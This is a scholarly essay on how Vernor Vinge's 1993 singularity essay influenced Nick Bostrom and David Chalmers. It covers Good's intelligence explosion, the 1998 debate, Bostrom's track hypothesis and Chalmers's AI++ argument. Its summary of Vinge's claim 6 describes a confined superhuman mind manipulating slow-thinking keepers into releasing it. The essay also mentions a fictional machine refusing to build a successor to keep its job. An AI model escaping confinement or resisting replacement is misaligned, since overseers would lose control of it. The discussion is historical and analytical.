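# Vernor Vinge's influence on Nick Bostrom's and David Chalmers's work on superintelligence

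## What Vinge claimed in 1993 and what would count as influence

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was an American science fiction novelist and, according to his entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, a professor of mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000. In 1993 he predicted that within thirty years technology would produce minds more intelligent than any human, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher who spent much of his career at Oxford, argued in *How Long Before Superintelligence* (1998) for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. He called it superintelligence, meaning an intellect far above the best human minds in practically every field. David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher best known for work on consciousness, published "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" in the *Journal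 of Consciousness Studies* in 2010. All three expected roughly the same event, but that alone doesn't show that the philosophers got the idea from Vinge, who had borrowed part of it himself.

Vinge recalled in a 2001 interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, that he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He then wrote a short opinion piece for the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, a popular science magazine. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he called it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity." The piece compared the arrival of greater intelligences to the centre of a black hole, which nobody can see into. Vinge added that science fiction writers already faced this problem, since an author who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for readers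 to follow the plot.

Vinge (1993) made the full argument ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he presented at the VISION-21 Symposium, sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute, on March 30–31. *Whole Earth Review*, a general magazine, ran a slightly changed version that winter. Philosophers did not look for arguments in either place. The essay is brisk and jokey, like a talk, and its reference list includes both *Dune* and work by the philosopher John Searle.

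### Eight claims

The essay contains at least eight claims, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

1. Superhuman intelligence is likely between 2005 and 2030. Vinge extrapolated from decades of steady growth in computer hardware. AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing for thirty years, so he committed himself to dates and said that anything earlier or later would surprise him.

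2. It may come by four routes. Engineers may build a superhuman AI. Large computer networks, together with their users, may "wake up." Interfaces between people and computers may become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman. Biologists may improve the human brain. Vinge treated the number of routes as a reason for confidence in the outcome.

3. Greater than human intelligence would set off runaway progress. Vinge's analogy is evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can try out a "what if" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speed would open a comparable gap, and among their inventions would be still more intelligent minds, at shorter and shorter intervals. Two processes run together here, rising intelligence and shrinking design cycles, and Chalmers later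 separated them.

4. What follows is unknowable. Existing models of the future fail at this point. Vinge wrote that authors of "hard" science fiction, who try to extrapolate carefully from real technology, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future."

5. If the Singularity is possible, competition makes it unavoidable. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that outlaws the work only ensures that someone else finishes first. People can still influence the starting conditions, Vinge thought, much as a small push can start an avalanche, though it may not be clear which push is the right one.

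6. Neither confinement nor built-in rules would keep such a mind safe. Eric Drexler, the theorist of nanotechnology, had argued that people could lock superhuman machines away and use their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine themselves locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's planning would then pass in about half a minute on the masters' clock, and sooner or later the prisoner would offer some "helpful advice" that happened to open the door. As for rules in the style of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, any set strict enough to be safe would also make the machine less able than unrestricted rivals, and human competition would favour the rivals.

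7. Strong superhumanity matters more than weak. Weak superhumanity is a human-like mind that merely runs faster; strong superhumanity is a mind better in kind. A dog's mind running at enormous speed for a thousand years would probably never arrive at a human insight. Vinge complained that most speculation about superintelligence had only the fast version in view.

8. Intelligence amplification may be the easier road. This is Vinge's name for reaching superhuman intelligence through networks and human-computer interfaces instead of a separate AI. Evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in building a human mind, so extending one should be easier than working out what it is and then constructing another. Vinge suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, and treating the internet as a combined human and machine tool.

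Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be the safer way to reach superintelligence, but he admitted that he could not show that it was. He wrote that amplifying individuals could produce "a rather sinister elite," and that a creature designed from scratch might turn out kinder than an amplified human, because people have evolved over millions of years to be hostile towards competitors.

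Vinge was also inconsistent about how unpredictable the future would be after the singularity. Kevin Kelly, in a passage that Elon University reproduces, quotes him as saying that things are "completely unknowable" past that point. But the closing pages of his 1993 essay describe the post-singularity world in some detail. Strongly superhuman minds would communicate far faster than speech or writing allows, and parts of one self could be copied and merged with another. An ethics made for separate, unchanging individuals would fit such beings badly. Vinge recommended thinking about strong superhumanity to get the best available guesses about that world. The essay fits a milder claim better than it fits the remark Kelly quotes: people can say something general about the future but can't extrapolate the detail a novelist needs. The difference matters for Bostrom and Chalmers because Bostrom in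 1998 counted unpredictability as only one of three meanings of "singularity," and Chalmers uses the word only for the intelligence explosion.

### What Good had already argued

The runaway in claim 3 comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, wrote up talks from 1962 and 1963. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people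 need ever make, provided that it "is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because a machine that can design a better one might find the next improvement harder or might not want to make it. Good addressed only the second possibility. He cited a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job, and answered that the machine could still improve itself gradually by adding new equipment. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since human brains are easier to make by ordinary reproduction. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.

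Good was less cheerful about the result than the famous passage suggests. He cited an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and valued the machine at a million times that, a "megakeynes," but noted that "the sign is uncertain." He wrote that the human race might become redundant and that the machine might feel pain. Yet he opened the paper by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

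Vinge quoted Good's central passage at length and said that it "captured the essence of the runaway," but complained that Good stopped short of the most disturbing consequences. Vinge mainly added that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Good had made control a condition without saying whether people could meet it. Vinge argued that they could not, and gave his reasons in claims 5 and 6. He also added the 2005–2030 window and the distinction between weak and strong superhumanity.

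Good had anticipated more of the rest of the essay than Vinge realised in 1993. Vinge's quotation stops just before Good's remark that the explosion "will transform society in an unimaginable way," which is included in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. Good was already describing unpredictability there, though without the image of an opaque wall. He also anticipated intelligence amplification, since he expected the best intellectual work before ultraintelligence to come from "symbiotic" partnerships between people and machines, with chess as his example. Vinge reread the paper in 2003 for a set of annotations, printed in Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (2013), where he acknowledged that it was even more insightful than the passage he had quoted and mentioned the symbiosis and the chess teams.

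Even the idea that people could lose control to machines predates Vinge. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early arguments about AI, quotes Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to soon outstrip human powers and at some stage "take control." It also lists a 1959 lecture in which Good described an "explosion," which he called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and said such machines would need goals friendly to people.

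In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in history, after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam was paraphrasing, so it is unclear which of them supplied the word. Vinge cited the passage in 1993 and noted that von Neumann appeared to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." In the 2001 interview, Vinge said he looked for precursors while preparing the NASA talk, ten years after the panel, so he probably came to the term independently.

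### Vinge's doubts

Vinge allowed that the Singularity might never happen. He mentioned the arguments of Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose against machine minds, but spent longer on hardware. In August 1992 the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation had held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. A minority of participants thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Most expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, in which case the brain could be ten billion times as powerful as the machines of 1992.

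If that last group was right, Vinge wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design. Some computers would be very powerful, but engineers would have no way to improve them further. Digital signal processing might be superb, but nothing would ever "wake up." People would probably regard the period as a golden age, and it would also be the end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had forecast in 1969.

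By 2003 Vinge thought he had missed the best objection, which was that engineers might get the raw computing power and still fail to organise it into anything superhuman. In the annotations he put this as a half-serious law that the most software can achieve grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. If hardware power doubled every two years, that maximum would rise by only a fixed amount every two years. He told people to watch large software projects for signs of which outcome was more likely. In the same notes he distinguished a hard takeoff, in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a soft one lasting decades or more. He thought only a soft takeoff would leave much room for planning.

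In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) told a story in which the Singularity never arrives. Ambitious software projects collapse, customers stop wanting faster chips that nobody can use properly, manufacturers slow down, and hardware progress ends without hitting any physical limit. In 2040, ageing nerds in retirement homes wonder what happened to the Singularity. Vinge still considered the Singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe.

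### Evidence for influence

Historians of ideas distrust the word "influence." In *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa*, a Finnish critique of tracing influences, Hyrkkänen (1983) considers intellectual influence practically impossible to prove. The historian Quentin Skinner has suggested that showing influence requires showing that the later author knew the earlier work, could not have found the ideas elsewhere, and could not have developed them alone. Hardly any case could meet the last condition. A weaker case can still be reasonable, and three kinds of evidence bear on whether Vinge influenced Bostrom and Chalmers.

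The most direct evidence of influence is citation or, better, open debate. A citation makes it likely that the author at least knew of the work, but sometimes little else. *Core Elements in the Process of Citing Publications* (2017) describes "perfunctory" citations, which an author makes without comment and which have no firm bearing on the author's immediate concerns. Such citations are common. *Status drives how we cite* (2020) reports a survey of 9,380 authors about 17,154 of their citations, 54% of which reflected little or no influence. Philosophers' citations may be somewhat better evidence, since philosophers more often engage critically with what they cite, according to a study summarised in *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (2025). Citations can also understate influence. Authors tend to cite the first substantial work on a topic, so a philosopher who learned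 of the intelligence explosion from Vinge might well credit Good. Debate is harder to dismiss as evidence. The economist Robin Hanson collected a set of comments on Vinge's Singularity, and Bostrom responded to Vinge's own claims in an exchange with him in 1998.

Shared arguments are weaker evidence of influence, and how weak depends on the claim. A philosopher who writes that smarter machines would build smarter machines could have got the idea from Good or from common sense. One who uses the example of a sped-up dog's mind to distinguish a faster mind from a better one, or who argues that the future is unpredictable because superhuman minds will shape it, is more likely to have read Vinge. Arguments about confining such machines fall between these cases, since Drexler had discussed confinement in 1986.

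Other scholars can report what the texts leave out, such as who was reading whom, but much of their testimony concerns Vinge's fame. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist Quiggin (2026) reposted a 2005 book review in which he traces the term "singularity" to conversations between Ulam and von Neumann and credits Vinge with popularising the idea in the 1980s and 1990s. This is good evidence of Vinge's public reputation, but it doesn't establish where Bostrom or Chalmers found the argument. Scholars who repeat the usual story may also have checked it no more closely than anyone else.

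## Bostrom's citations of Vinge and their 1998 exchange

### "How Long Before Superintelligence?"

Bostrom was at the London School of Economics when he released version 1.1 of "How Long Before Superintelligence?" on December 10, 1997. He revised the paper in October 1998 and added postscripts until 2008. His definition of superintelligence hardly changed. It covered wisdom and social skills as well as science, and a superintelligence could be a computer, a network of computers or brain tissue grown in a laboratory. In the revised paper he excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single person. Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example.

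Most of the paper is about when the necessary hardware and software might exist. The human brain has about 10^11 neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses. Each synapse carries about 100 signals a second, and Bostrom allowed five bits per signal, which gives roughly 10^17 operations a second. He thought the true figure could not be much higher and might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often fire together to get one signal through the noise. The roboticist Hans Moravec had compared the human retina with computer programs that detect edges in an image, then scaled the result to the whole brain and got 10^14. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008 and Bostrom's between 2015 and 2024.

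For the software, Bostrom proposed imitating the brain's learning rules, and guessed that neuroscientists would need about fifteen years to work out enough of them. He expected there to be few rules, since the cortex seems to be a general-purpose learner. For example, when experimenters rerouted visual signals to the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features.

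In 1997 Bostrom gave two reasons for expecting superintelligence soon after human-level AI. AI would help build better AI, which would help build still better AI, and so on. It might also be possible to copy skills from several outstanding AIs and combine them in one. The revised paper added more reasons. Even if nobody improved the software, a chip twice as fast would make the same AI think twice as fast. A few more doublings would produce "what has been called 'weak superintelligence'", a mind with about human abilities that runs much faster. Funding would also soar once AI reached the human level. The obvious weak point in the argument is that Bostrom did not ask whether each improvement would be harder to find than the last.

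Bostrom was confident that people would want to build superintelligence, because every step towards it brings profits or military advantage and no step is a natural place to stop. He expected serious political opposition only once machines approached the human level. Even then, some people would not mind machines gradually replacing humans, and the rest might fail to agree on a ban or to enforce one. He concluded that people would build superintelligence if they could guarantee it would never harm them, and would probably build it even if they could not. His argument resembles Vinge's 1993 argument that competition makes the outcome unavoidable, but is more cautious.

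In the 2008 postscript, Bostrom said that he had only outlined the case for superintelligence by 2033, and that someone could also outline a case against it. All things considered, he put the probability below 50%. In *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), he had given superintelligence more than a 50% chance of arriving within forty years. The earlier forecast allowed a few more years, so he may not have changed his mind much.

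### Whom Bostrom named, and whom he didn't

Bostrom did not mention Vinge or Good anywhere in version 1.1, including the reference list, or in the body of the revised paper. The feedback loop is Good's argument, but in 1997 Bostrom seems to have treated it as a common idea that needed no attribution.

The people Bostrom did name were Moravec, for the hardware, and the AI researcher Hugo de Garis. De Garis thought there could be a war between "cosmists," who want to build machines superior to humans, and "terras," who want to stop them. The passage on danger in version 1.1 uses de Garis's word "artilect," short for "artificial intellect." A reader who had only this version would conclude that Bostrom got his worries about superintelligence from de Garis.

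*Predictions from Philosophy?* points the same way. In it, Bostrom called for a new "philosophy of superintelligence" and cited Moravec, de Garis, Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky for the view that superintelligence might come soon. Some of his material does resemble Vinge's. He thought superintelligence might come through AI, large computer networks, drugs that improve the brain, or combinations of biology and electronics. He also asked whether a superintelligence could outwit people into serving its aims despite strict precautions, which is the question behind Vinge's example of a prisoner whose masters think slowly. But this resemblance alone is weak evidence that Vinge influenced him, because these were standard topics among people who discussed superintelligence, and Drexler had covered some of them in the 1980s.

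The unattributed phrase "weak superintelligence" is better evidence. Vinge's term for the same thing was "weak superhumanity." Bostrom's phrase is missing from version 1.1, so he added it later. He dated his main revision October 25, 1998, five weeks after a public debate about Vinge's essay ended. In that debate, Bostrom had suggested that the first "(weak) superintelligences" might be uploads, meaning human minds copied from a brain into a computer. Vinge remarked in the same debate that uploads would give only weak superhumanity if nothing changed except their speed.

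By 2005 Bostrom was using both terms, "weak" and "strong." In that year's postscript he described a fast upload as "weakly superintelligent" and wrote that improving its architecture might produce "strong superintelligence," which would be functionally superior as well as faster. Vinge had made the same distinction, and Bostrom very probably took it from him, either directly or through someone who had read him. It gave Bostrom a useful label, but his argument from faster chips does not depend on it.

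Bostrom also belonged to a circle in which people read Vinge closely. At the end of the revised paper he thanked five people for especially helpful suggestions, and all five had been invited to the debate. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) traced his best-known book to ideas he had met two decades earlier, when he became a transhumanist. Transhumanists want people to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, and many of them expected the Singularity. Bostrom would have found it hard to avoid Vinge's ideas in that company, whether or not he had read the 1993 essay by 1997.

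### The debate of 1998

Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, complained that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine the idea properly. He therefore invited 34 people to comment specifically on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to each. An open discussion ran from September 6 to 20 on the Extropians email list, where many transhumanists met. Good was among the 34 invited but did not contribute.

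Bostrom called his comment "Singularity and Predictability." *The Transhumanist Reader*, an anthology from 2013, has the full text alongside comments by Anders Sandberg and six others. Bostrom began by declaring himself "in close agreement with much of what Vinge has said," and approved of Vinge's treating the singularity as a likely scenario and not a certainty. He then complained that people used the word for at least three different things:

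- **Verticality:** a point in time at which technological development becomes extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence:** the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
- **Unpredictability:** a point in time beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what they can deduce directly from physics.

Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but Bostrom could not tell which of them belonged to the definition. If superintelligence arrived and progress became extremely fast, but people could still predict a good deal, one could say either that the singularity had not happened or that it had happened and Vinge was wrong about what it would be like. Bostrom considered this question purely verbal, but worth settling so that people would not talk past one another.

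Bostrom also considered what would happen if nanotechnology, the ability to build things molecule by molecule, came without superintelligence. Progress would be very fast by the standards of 1998, but he did not think there would be a singularity, because human engineers would still face enormous design problems. Superintelligence without nanotechnology might be enough for a singularity. He agreed with Vinge that the arrival of greater intelligence was the essential event.

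### Bostrom's case against Unpredictability

Bostrom's main disagreement was with Unpredictability. He read it as a claim that people cannot know what the world will be like after the singularity, which is much stronger than saying they know little about it yet. If the stronger claim were true, nobody would have a reason to try to make the singularity go well, since nobody could tell what present actions would lead to. He thought making Unpredictability part of the definition had created "a mental block."

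This shows why the claim matters, but not that it is false. To refute it, Bostrom needed examples of things people can predict, and he offered two. First, a superintelligence would start colonising space in a sphere that expands at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Second, if there were several competing superintelligences, which he doubted, economic theory would predict some of their behaviour. The colonisation example is less secure than it looks, because Bostrom had to assume that a superintelligence would want to expand, even if physics shows that it could. He had defended that assumption in *Predictions from Philosophy?* on the grounds that a civilisation that spreads can have more of whatever it values and is safer from aggressive rivals.

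His more ambitious argument was that to predict the distant future, one might only need to know what the creators of superintelligence will want. He reasoned that people will create or become the first superintelligences, so they should be able to influence the values those superintelligences have. A superintelligence would have advanced enough technology to make the world conform to its values.

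Bostrom called the resulting view the track hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, influential people are likely to hold only a fairly small number of values when superintelligence arrives. Each value defines an end state, which Bostrom called an attractor, in which the world contains as much of that value as possible. If the value is pleasure, for example, the attractor is a universe with matter arranged to produce the most pleasure. Once history starts along one of these tracks, it continues to the attractor. People could therefore list the possible end states without knowing which one history would reach.

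Bostrom had already worked on this idea in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, an essay he first dated April 1997 and last modified on September 19, 1998, during the open discussion. There he imagined that every civilisation like ours produces one of two fanatical religions, which takes over the planet and then converts the universe into monuments to its god. Nobody could say in advance which religion would win, but an observer could predict that the universe would be filled with one kind of monument or the other. Bostrom admitted that the story was "somewhat ludicrous," but it shows how someone can make a general prediction without knowing the details. The essay does not refer to Vinge, and Bostrom based the argument on his own ideas about how powerful agents would reshape the world and even their own desires.

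In the 1998 comment, Bostrom also warned against assuming that a sufficiently intelligent being would rebel and adopt some nobler purpose. He argued that a superintelligence need not have human psychology and could, without contradiction, want only to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. In his view, intelligence does not by itself determine what a mind wants, so the values its makers give it can last.

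The track hypothesis depends on the makers of a superintelligence giving it the values they intend. Bostrom thought it could end up with unintended values only if someone made "a serious mistake," and he found it hard to imagine why anyone would choose to build the park-bench machine. If such mistakes are easy to make, the makers' wishes are a poor basis for predicting the future, and many more outcomes are possible. Five years earlier, Vinge had been more pessimistic about controlling a superintelligence.

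Bostrom did accept that someone who knew the universe would end up with the greatest possible amount of pleasure might still be unable to work out which physical structure would produce it, and could not imagine how it would feel. In this sense, he wrote, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish, though people could still predict much of what posthumans would do.

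### Vinge's reply

Vinge reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that it would produce forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past." He used "singularity" to mean a place where a simple model fails and people need a more complicated one, and added that he had never meant that anything would become infinite.

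Vinge agreed with Bostrom that the singularity was only one scenario and that nanotechnology alone would not cause it. He argued that without superintelligence, tools and design problems would become so complex that progress would level off. He treated Verticality as a plausible side effect of superintelligence and repeated his 1993 analogy with evolution, in which faster simulation brings faster progress. Hanson objected in the open discussion that economic growth had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years although human brains had not become faster, while computers had become vastly faster over the past century with little effect on growth. Vinge's analogy does not resolve that objection, since he did not say how much faster progress becomes when thinking speeds up.

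Vinge gave up a good deal on Unpredictability. He noted that audiences usually doubted whether anyone could build a machine with human intelligence, whereas these commentators mostly doubted that superhumans would be unknowable. He defended a "mild form" of the claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different and less knowable, and admitted that he had no "killer argument" for anything stronger. Over the previous five or ten years, he had come to take seriously a more moderate view, that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human one but have extraordinarily good intuition because so much was going on beneath it. On this view, people could imagine such a mind by extending what they know about their own.

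The mild claim does not refute Bostrom, who had not denied it. A world can be less understandable than any before it and still contain an expanding sphere of colonies, or matter arranged to suit its makers' values. Bostrom had attacked the claim that people can know nothing, and Vinge mostly stopped defending that claim. Vinge also accepted the practical point, writing that if the transition is slow, speculating about superhumans is "a matter of life and death," which makes sense only if speculation can tell people something. He moved closer to Bostrom on the Fermi paradox too, the question of why we see no sign of extraterrestrial civilisations. Bostrom had rejected Vinge's suggestion that such civilisations are too strange for people to interact with. In his reply to the novelist David Brin, Vinge said that intelligent species destroying themselves would be a better explanation than the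 Singularity.

Vinge conceded the argument but said that his intuition still supported the stronger view. On September 19, a day before the discussion closed, he explained why he preferred the word "singularity" to "horizon." He thought the coming change would very likely be as large as the difference between a human and a chimpanzee or goldfish, and "horizon" sounded too much like past changes that people had been able to adapt to.

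Hanson was frustrated because he had expected a definite theory to examine. He decided that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come once there were superhumans. He didn't dispute that progress would become less understandable, but he wanted to know why Vinge expected within a few years what others might expect over a billion years. His complaint is fair. Vinge's willingness to drop the strongest version of Unpredictability made his position easier to believe, but it also gave philosophers less to adopt.

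### Later writings

In "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (2003), Bostrom changed the example from park benches to paperclips. A superintelligence whose only goal was to make paperclips would convert first the Earth and then more and more of space into facilities for making them. Bostrom was making the same point about intelligence and goals as in 1998, but he now used it to warn about what could happen if people chose the wrong goal. The paperclip example has become far more famous than anything in the debate with Vinge, where Bostrom had given an early version of it.

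In "A History of Transhumanist Thought" (2005), Bostrom credited Good with perhaps the first clear statement of a singularity based on AI, and said that Vinge had developed the idea in somewhat more detail in an influential paper. This is probably Bostrom's fairest short account of the idea's origins. It also makes it hard to treat Vinge as his only source for the intelligence explosion, whichever of the two he read first.

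Bostrom wrote in the opening chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) that the idea of a technological singularity had become widely popular, "starting with Vernor Vinge's seminal essay," but he declined to use the word "singularity" himself. He explained that people had used it in too many senses, a complaint he had already made in his 1998 comment, and that it had acquired utopian and almost religious associations that had nothing to do with his argument. He was interested in the intelligence explosion, and in particular the prospect of machine superintelligence.

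The book's structure resembles Vinge's essay more than its vocabulary does. Bostrom considered five paths to superintelligence: AI, whole brain emulation (his name for uploading), biological improvement of human brains, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. These are Vinge's four routes plus emulation. Like Vinge, Bostrom also reasoned that having several paths makes it more likely that one will succeed. The match is close enough to suggest Vinge's influence, especially since the book calls his essay seminal, but by 2014 none of the routes was unique to him.

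Bostrom used Vinge's list of paths to superintelligence but disagreed about which were promising. Vinge had thought that intelligence amplification through networks and interfaces might be easier than building a separate AI. Bostrom thought brain-computer interfaces were unlikely to lead to superintelligence, partly because surgery is risky and healthy people can already get information from a computer through their eyes. He expected better networks mainly to help people pursue the other paths, and he thought AI was the path most likely to lead there first.

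He also distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster, and corresponds to Vinge's weak superhumanity. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively far smarter, which is close to strong superhumanity. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing group. Neither of Vinge's terms covers this third form, although Vinge had imagined networks and their users becoming superhuman together. In the 1998 revision, Bostrom had refused to count the scientific community as a superintelligence because it was not an intellect. By 2014 he counted a sufficiently improved collective as one, which brought him closer to Vinge than he had been during their debate.

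## Chalmers's argument compared with Vinge's

### Where Chalmers got the idea

In a footnote to *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) wrote that these ideas had interested him since he was a student and that he first heard the word "singularity" in 1997. An invitation to the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York led him to think about the ideas further. Two years later, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, he recalled feeling in the early 1990s that he had thought of the intelligence explosion himself, although he had already come across it in Moravec's work. He found the word "singularity" on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. Vinge's 1993 essay has the word in its title, so Chalmers had almost certainly not read it when he first took up the idea.

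Chalmers opened his 2010 article with Good, whose passage on the ultraintelligent machine he quoted as the basic argument. He ended the quotation before the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to control it, which Vinge had included. This is slight evidence that Chalmers did not take the quotation from Vinge, though he could have cut the condition himself.

Chalmers mentioned Vinge five times, not counting two entries in the bibliography. He credited Vinge with introducing the term "singularity" in 1983, and said that Vinge's "influential 1993 article" and a 2005 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil had spread it. In one footnote he cited Vinge for noticing Ulam's report of the conversation with von Neumann, and in another he associated Vinge with an "event horizon" school of thought. He also listed Vinge's forecast of 2005 to 2030 beside Good's (by 2000), Yudkowsky's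 (by 2021) and Kurzweil's (by 2030).

Chalmers never quoted or disputed any of Vinge's arguments. He discussed confinement and uploading without mentioning Vinge, who had written about confinement and touched on the questions of identity that uploading raises. He did cite other novelists, Greg Egan and Robert Sawyer, for their fiction about uploading. He chose a 1932 story by John Campbell as a science fiction precedent for the intelligence explosion.

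Chalmers complained that academics had largely ignored the singularity, and named Bostrom among the few exceptions, along with Hanson, Moravec and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. He cited Bostrom's "How Long Before Superintelligence?" and took his definition of brain emulation from a report by Sandberg and Bostrom. Although Vinge was a mathematics professor when he wrote the 1993 essay, Chalmers introduced him as a science fiction writer and left him off the list of academics.

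### Three schools and one definition

Chalmers took the phrase "event horizon" from Yudkowsky, who had sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). Yudkowsky gave each school a core claim and a stronger one:

- **Accelerating change:** technological change feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than people expect from experience. The strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves that let people date inventions in advance. Yudkowsky's examples included Kurzweil.
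- **Event horizon:** technology will soon improve on human intelligence and produce a future different in kind. The strong claim is that nobody can predict that future, because predicting what a superhuman mind will do takes a mind at least as intelligent. Vinge was the only advocate Yudkowsky listed.
- **Intelligence explosion:** more intelligent minds will be better at increasing intelligence. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Yudkowsky listed Good and himself.

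Yudkowsky thought that the three core claims supported one another but that the strong claims tended to conflict. For example, if superhuman minds are unpredictable, nobody can extend current trends past the point when such minds arrive.

Chalmers cited this scheme in a footnote and then distinguished three senses of "singularity" of his own. In the loose sense, the word means ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the very strict sense, it means a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. He chose a moderate sense, an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, whether or not machines also get faster and faster.

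Vinge does not fit neatly into one school, because he based his predicted dates on hardware trends but also expected runaway improvement. In one passage he called the "intellectual runaway" the essence of the Singularity, though earlier in the same essay he had said the essence was superhumanity. So Chalmers's definition keeps an idea that mattered a great deal to Vinge, even though Chalmers associated him with a different school.

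### From AI to AI++

Chalmers defined AI as artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. People will create AI within centuries.
2. Once there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. Once there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

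Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++ within centuries, allowing an extra century or so for the later steps. Each premise assumes no defeaters, which he defines as anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. He kept the definition narrow because the conclusion would be trivially true if a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity.

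Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. The emulation argument is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would be an AI. The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. This argument is weaker, as he partly acknowledged, because evolution may have needed enormous luck or a history too complex for anyone to repeat.

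Vinge had conceded that if Searle or Penrose was right about machine minds, the Singularity might never happen. Chalmers showed that Vinge had conceded too much. Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce, but engineers might build artificial systems that use those processes too. Searle objects that a machine could behave exactly like a person and still lack a mind. Chalmers replied by defining intelligence purely in terms of behaviour, since a machine that behaves superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it understands anything. He thought the most important remaining objection was that nonphysical processes help to control the brain and that nobody can reproduce them, but he saw little evidence for it.

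Vinge covered the second premise in a parenthesis, saying there was "little doubt" that more intelligent beings would soon follow human-level ones. Chalmers argued for it using the idea of an extendible method, which is a method of creating intelligence that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are probably extendible, but ordinary reproduction is not obviously so, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. If engineers create AI by an extendible method, they should soon be able to create AI+ by improving the method.

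Emulation alone fails this test because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. At the 2009 summit, according to Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), Chalmers rejected emulation as the path to superintelligence and suggested evolving AI instead. In his own article, he wrote that emulation could help, since researchers could run emulated brains on faster hardware, modify them, or study them to find an extendible method.

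The third premise is Good's argument in a more exact form. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ and AI₀ its creator. Suppose AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀ by some ratio, and each machine can create another that is more intelligent than itself by at least the same ratio. Then, after enough generations, there will be AI++.

The middle supposition depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the assumption that gains in intelligence bring at least proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considered this the argument's most crucial assumption, and Good's reasoning does not establish it.

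### How fast the numbers grow

Chalmers suggested a hundred times human intelligence as a possible threshold for AI++. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th crosses that threshold, since 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107. If the gains are instead 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, every generation still improves on the last, but intelligence levels off at about 21% above where it started, far below AI++.

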